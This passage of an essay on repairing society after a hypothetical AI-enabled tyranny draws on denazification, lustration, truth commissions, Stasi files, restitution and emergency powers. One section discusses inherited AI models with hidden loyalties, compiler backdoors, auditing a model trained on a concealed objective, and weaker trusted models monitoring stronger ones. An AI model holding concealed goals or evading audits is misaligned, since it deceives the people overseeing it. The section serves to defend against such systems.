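| Occupation zone | Committed anti-Semites, 1996 and 2006 | Difference from what earlier voting predicts |
|---|---|---|
| American | 6.7% | 1.9 points higher |
| French | 7.6% | 2.9 points higher |
| British | 3.9% | 0.6 points lower |
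| Soviet | 3.0% | 1.7 points lower |

Another test compared towns within 100 kilometres of the border between the American and British zones. In two versions of it, people on the British side scored about 0.35 points lower on a seven-point scale of hostility to Jews. In the third, which had the smallest sample, the difference was 0.13 points and could easily have been due to chance.

Voigtländer and Voth conclude that punishing the leaders and sparing most followers let ordinary Germans distance themselves from Nazism, while the American approach caused resentment. That is plausible, but the French zone doesn't fit it well. The AlliiertenMuseum describes both French and British practice as much narrower and more pragmatic than American practice, yet the French zone had the highest share of committed anti-Semites. Few of the surveyed towns were in the French zone, so this may be chance. The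 Soviet zone is hard to interpret because forty years of communism followed. Even the border comparison has a weakness. German states run their own schools and most state borders followed the zones, so a difference in teaching since 1949 could look like an effect of denazification.

The population's attitudes at the start are also uncertain. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on Antisemitism in the American Zone (December 1946)* reports a poll of 3,006 people in the American zone and 409 in West Berlin. Anti-Semitic respondents generally still thought National Socialism had been a basically good idea. The poll didn't cover the other zones, so it can't show whether people there started with similar attitudes.

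Compulsory lessons seem to have worked poorly. The Americans made many Germans visit concentration camps or watch films about them, and people who were there remembered that the authorities couldn't make those who attended look. In 1947 the American military governor's adviser on Jewish affairs, Rabbi Philip Bernstein, predicted that if the army left, "there would be pogroms on the following day".

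A successor to a world regime would have even more reason to be selective. Investigating a quarter of the worked case's 7.2 billion survivors would mean 1.8 billion cases. The British handed their denazification programme to German panels, which processed 2 million questionnaires in a population of 22 million. The same proportion of the survivors would still mean about 650 million questionnaires. The Allies could also stay in Germany while they waited for results, but the survivors of a world regime would have no outside power to occupy them and would have to re-educate themselves.

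### Removing officials

Post-communist countries had no occupying army and mostly relied on lustration, which means screening people for past work with the secret police or high rank in the party. Depending on the country, people found to have such a past could lose a public job or simply have their past made public.

*Lustration of Informers to Promote Trust* (Horne, 2024) reports that countries in the region with more extensive programmes generally gained more political trust, though more slowly than reformers had hoped. The effect on people's trust in each other was small or unclear. One reason may be that collaboration was poor evidence of character. People informed to protect their families, to get ahead or to avoid punishment, and a file linked even Lech Wałęsa, who led Solidarity and became Poland's president, to the secret police.

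*The impact of lustration on democratization in postcommunist countries* finds that, across 12 countries, compulsory changes in employment were more strongly associated with democracy than symbolic measures were. But democratic governments may have been more willing to pass such laws, which is hard to rule out with so few countries. Horne's *Similar Measures and Divergent Outcomes* finds that the same measures can affect trust, democracy and corruption differently, helping with some while worsening others or making no difference to them.

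An experiment can test lustration without comparing countries that chose it with countries that didn't. *Lustration systems and trust* (Choi and David, 2012) used one in nationwide surveys in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to test three ways of dealing with tainted officials. Dismissing officials and having them confess both raised trust in government and in the officials themselves. Exposing an official's past made people trust him less. Survey answers don't show how people would treat a real colleague ten years later, but the confession result is useful because a successor that can't replace its staff could ask them to admit what they did.

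A successor government would probably have to keep most of the old regime's officials. After 60 years, nearly every judge and engineer would have worked for the regime, so a test of membership would exclude almost everyone. A test of conduct would be fairer but much slower. Postwar Bavaria suggests that a democracy can survive a very incomplete purge. In 1951, 94% of Bavaria's judges and prosecutors were former Nazis. However, they worked under Allied supervision and a new constitution, and many Nazi criminals escaped punishment because the purge was incomplete.

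### Truth commissions and trials

A truth commission collects testimony about a regime's crimes and publishes an account. It may also offer something in return for confession, as in South Africa, where the commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes. More than 7,000 people applied, and it refused most of them. It also passed several hundred cases to prosecutors, who took very few to court.

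The best test of confession comes from Sierra Leone, where the economists Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi studied 200 villages after the civil war. A charity held reconciliation forums in a randomly chosen half of them. Victims described what had happened to them, and some perpetrators confessed and asked forgiveness. People in these villages forgave more, had more friends and contributed more to public projects, but they also suffered more depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Both the benefits and the harms were still present almost three years later. Telling the truth helped the community but harmed some victims' mental health, so a successor that wants public testimony should make it voluntary and offer witnesses treatment.

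Trials require much better evidence against each person, and they can provoke people who still have guns. Argentina convicted five members of its former juntas in 1985. In 1986, under pressure from the army, it passed a law that set a short deadline for new prosecutions. After an army revolt at Easter 1987, it passed another that excused most officers who had followed orders, and a new president later pardoned the convicted leaders. The Supreme Court struck down both laws in 2005, and courts have since convicted more than a thousand people, though the twenty-year delay denied many victims justice.

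Comparisons between countries also suggest that combining measures works best. In 2010, Tricia Olsen, Leigh Payne and Andrew Reiter found that trials combined with amnesties were associated with better human rights. Neither trials alone nor amnesties alone were associated with improvement, and truth commissions alone were associated with worse human rights. Governments choose these measures partly according to how strong their opponents are, so the comparison can't show that the combination caused the improvement.

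In the worked case, many of the guilty could no longer be tried. A man who ordered killings at 30 in the regime's fifth year would be 85 when it fell. Automation would also leave fewer suspects. If machines did the killing, a court could try whoever gave the order, those who built the system knowing its purpose, and perhaps nobody else.

### The Stasi files

A law of December 1991 gave East Germans the right to read what the Stasi had written about them. The archive holds 111 kilometres of documents, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Stasi Records Archive*. Public bodies can also ask the archive whether people in prominent positions collaborated with the Stasi. Land Sachsen-Anhalt's *Statistisches Material 2025* (2026) still tabulates these checks on ministry staff up to 2025.

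By the end of 2020, about 2.17 million people had applied to see their Stasi files, and in roughly two fifths of cases the archive found nothing. Many others have chosen not to look. *Why people choose deliberate ignorance in times of societal transformation* (Hertwig and Ellerbrock, 2022) cites a representative survey of 2,317 people who had been adults in East Germany. Of those who thought a file on them might exist, only 28% had applied to see it.

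Hertwig and Ellerbrock then surveyed 134 volunteers who believed they had a file but hadn't asked to see it. The most common reason, chosen by 78%, was that the information no longer mattered to them, though almost all of them also gave other reasons. Of all respondents, 58% worried that a colleague had informed on them, and 55% worried that a friend or relative had. In longer interviews with 22 other people, nobody mentioned punishment or accountability, but none of the 22 had suffered severe persecution, and people who had might feel differently. Many people still apply to see their files. DPA International's *Thousands of Germans access Stasi files, 35 years after reunification* (2025) reports 16,213 applications in the first half of 2025.

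Germany lets people decide for themselves whether to read their Stasi files. That rule seems right, and reading the files might be less painful after an AI-enabled tyranny. If machines did most of the listening, fewer people would discover that a friend had betrayed them. But a recording of one person's kitchen also includes everyone who visited, so opening each file would expose many other people without their consent.

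The archive would also be very useful for blackmail, so the government in power shouldn't control it. In *On Reading My Stasi Files* (The National Interest, 1994), an American describes waiting a year and a half for permission to read his own file and says the new government had deliberately destroyed or withheld some of the files.

### Returning property

Post-communist governments disagreed about whether to return what their predecessors had taken. Germany decided that owners should normally get the property itself back, and received about two million claims. Investors avoided factories that might belong to someone else, so the government soon had to let them buy disputed property and pay the claimant instead. Hungary gave former owners vouchers that they could spend on land or shares. Poland has never passed a general restitution law.

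Every scheme for returning seized property needs a starting date, and that date determines who counts as a victim. Czechoslovakia chose 25 February 1948, when the communists took power. This initially excluded most Jewish families whose property the Nazis had taken, and the Germans whom Czechoslovakia had expelled after the war.

The case for returning a particular house also weakens with time. Suppose the regime took it in its first year, and the owner and each descendant had two children. After two generations, four grandchildren might claim a house where another family had lived for almost 60 years. Compensation would usually be fairer than eviction. If the regime had altered the land records, its successor might not be able to identify the grandchildren, and an equal payment to everyone might do less injustice than deciding a million claims on doubtful evidence. The case for taking property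 back is stronger when the people who stole it are still living off it, particularly if it is valuable enough to buy political power.

### AI systems that nobody can vouch for

A successor that inherits AI systems needs a way to check them for hidden loyalties. The obvious tool is another AI system, but the regime may have built that one too.

Computer scientists have faced a simpler version of this problem. In 1984, Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, the program that turns readable code into a form a machine can run, could add a back door to other programs and to every new version of itself. Inspecting the readable code would not reveal the back door. David Wheeler later developed a test that rebuilds the suspect compiler using a second, independent one and checks whether the results match exactly. No equivalent works well for today's AI, because two training runs usually produce different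 models even when nobody has tampered with either.

Auditors can still find some hidden aims. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The team that failed had no access to the model's parameters or training data. This is another reason to save the regime's records first, since the training data may be the best evidence of its systems' aims. But the teams knew there was something to find, had other AI tools they could trust, and were studying a model that did little to hinder them.

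Passing an audit is less reassuring than it seems, because every copy of a model would share any hidden loyalty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the regime built a hidden loyalty into its main model, and that an audit would detect it 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. After the model passes, the chance falls to about 1.1%. If the successors then run a million copies, there is about a 1.1% chance that all of them are disloyal.

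Successors could reduce the danger from a strong AI system they don't trust by using a weaker one they do trust to watch it. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this approach in 2023, having the weaker model pass the stronger model's most suspicious work to human reviewers. In the worked case, the only models that successors have good reason to trust might be 60 years old, from an archive sealed before the takeover. These models would be poor at judging newer systems but might spot crude sabotage.

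The American purge of German officials is a warning against removing every inherited AI system at once. The successors would do better to remove them gradually, as people learn to do the work or builders produce replacements, starting with weapons and communications and ending with farms. The comparison with officials is limited because a former Nazi clerk could retire or change his mind, and he couldn't copy himself as an AI system might.

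If the regime's AI systems may have experiences, deleting them might be killing. Storing them avoids this, but someone could use them again. A reasonable compromise would be to keep them on drives that can be unlocked only if several independent groups agree.

### Claims that nobody can collect

Redistributing what the regime took in space is harder because the owners may be impossible to reach. If the successors offered a trade to a settlement 100 light years away, the answer would take at least 200 years to arrive, so a government about seven generations later would have to keep their promise.

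Most of the galaxy may still be unclaimed, however, if the successors' probes are faster and the regime's outposts don't launch better ones of their own. Dividing its roughly 250 billion stars equally among 7.2 billion survivors would give each person about 35, but it would exclude everyone born later, and people who needed money would sell early to whoever was already rich. Leases that expired after a few centuries would leave some decisions to later generations, but someone would have to be able to enforce them. If defenders have the advantage over attackers, tenants who refused to leave would effectively own their stars.

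### People with engineered values

The hardest repair involves people the regime altered or designed to want what it wanted. One view is that the successors should give them the values they would have had without the regime. This makes good sense for someone the regime altered at 40. She had values before, her friends may remember them, and restoring them resembles treating an injury.

Restoring a person's original values makes much less sense if the regime designed her from the start. If it chose her embryo over another, she would never have existed without that choice. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. There are no values she would have had otherwise, so anyone who tried to "restore" them would have to invent them. Even if the regime edited a particular embryo, nobody could know what that child would have believed without the edit.

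A second view is that the successors should respect these people as they are. Everyone's values have causes they didn't choose, and forcibly changing an adult's mind is one of the worst things the old regime did. A milder version happened in the United States in the 1970s, when parents hired "deprogrammers" to abduct their adult children from new religious movements and argue with them until they gave in. Some deprogrammers went to prison for it. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that most people who joined the Unification Church, one of these movements, left on their own within about two years.

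But respecting people as they are means treating wants the tyrant chose for them as their own. If he designed servants to be content with servitude, their contentment is poor evidence that servitude is good for them. The philosopher Jon Elster made a similar point in 1983 about people who stop wanting what they can't have. Barker's converts could also leave because they were still able to doubt, whereas a person designed never to doubt would stay.

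Under the third view, a successor would widen people's choices without deciding what they should choose. For children, this resembles the "right to an open future" that the philosopher Joel Feinberg described in 1980, which forbids parents from closing off options before a child is old enough to judge them. Engineered people would learn how the regime had shaped them, meet others who live differently, and have a safe way to change if they wanted to.

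Offering a choice may do nothing for someone designed to refuse it. To widen her choices, the successors would first have to make her capable of doubt, which she doesn't want and which may be the biggest change anyone could make to her. No set of options is neutral, either. No school can prepare a child equally for every possible life, and whoever chooses the curriculum makes some lives more likely.

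The third view still seems the best default, provided that the successors don't force treatment on adults. They could offer restoration to people who had earlier values, ban designing any more children to be loyal, and require schools to teach every child that people disagree. Some designed adults would never change under this policy, and they might vote the old regime back in. The successors would therefore need constitutional limits that apply equally to everyone and that no majority could quickly remove. Those limits would restrict self-government, but less than denying a whole class of people the vote would.

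### How repair could create a second tyranny

Every repair described so far gives the successors a reason to keep the regime's tools. They need surveillance to find loyalists and control of computers to stop hidden copies of the regime's AI. They may believe, correctly, that most of the population has been indoctrinated, but a new tyrant would make the same claim. If there were a 2% chance each year that the holders of emergency powers would refuse to give them up, the chance of a refusal would be about 6% over three years and 18% over ten.

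A time limit is the oldest safeguard, but it works only while someone other than the ruler can enforce it. Roman dictators were limited to six months in office, and for about three centuries they obeyed the limit. But Sulla took the office without a limit in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933 was due to expire after four years, but Hitler's powerless parliament renewed it twice, and then he extended it himself.

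The successors could enforce the time limit technically, by making command codes expire on a fixed day unless an elected assembly renews them. The limit would then hold even under a dishonest ruler, but an enemy could wait for the codes to expire. A real emergency might also outlast the limit, and repairing AI systems could easily take longer than three years.

Divided control has the opposite weakness, since a group can use the same power to block abuse or necessary action. Suppose five people hold keys, and each has an independent 10% chance of being corrupt and a separate 10% chance of being unavailable when needed.

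| Keys needed to act | Chance that enough holders are corrupt to act alone | Chance that too few are available to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The number of key holders who must agree doesn't have to be the same for every order. One could be enough to make weapons stand down, while four would have to agree to use them. The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the five holders are independent. If they belong to one faction, or all take advice from the same inherited AI system, five keys may give little more protection than one.

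A ban on permanent decisions would limit what even a corrupt successor could do. It would forbid the government to give away star systems permanently, design new kinds of citizens or make its constitution unamendable. Ord has proposed something similar for humanity, a "long reflection" in which people make themselves safe and then think carefully before choosing anything irreversible. Hanson objected in 2021 that enforcing this would take a world authority able to stop anyone who went ahead. A successor to a world regime might already have that authority, which makes the ban more practical but also increases the danger the authority poses.

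Delay can also have permanent effects. While the successors deliberate, the regime's probes keep flying and elderly witnesses die. Some irreversible acts are good, such as destroying the only copy of a recipe for an engineered plague. The ban would therefore need exceptions, and a government that wanted to abuse them would claim its plans were urgent. A partial safeguard is to have a court that the government doesn't appoint rule on exceptions, and to make each one public before it takes effect. The successors may not have such a court in the first years after the fall.
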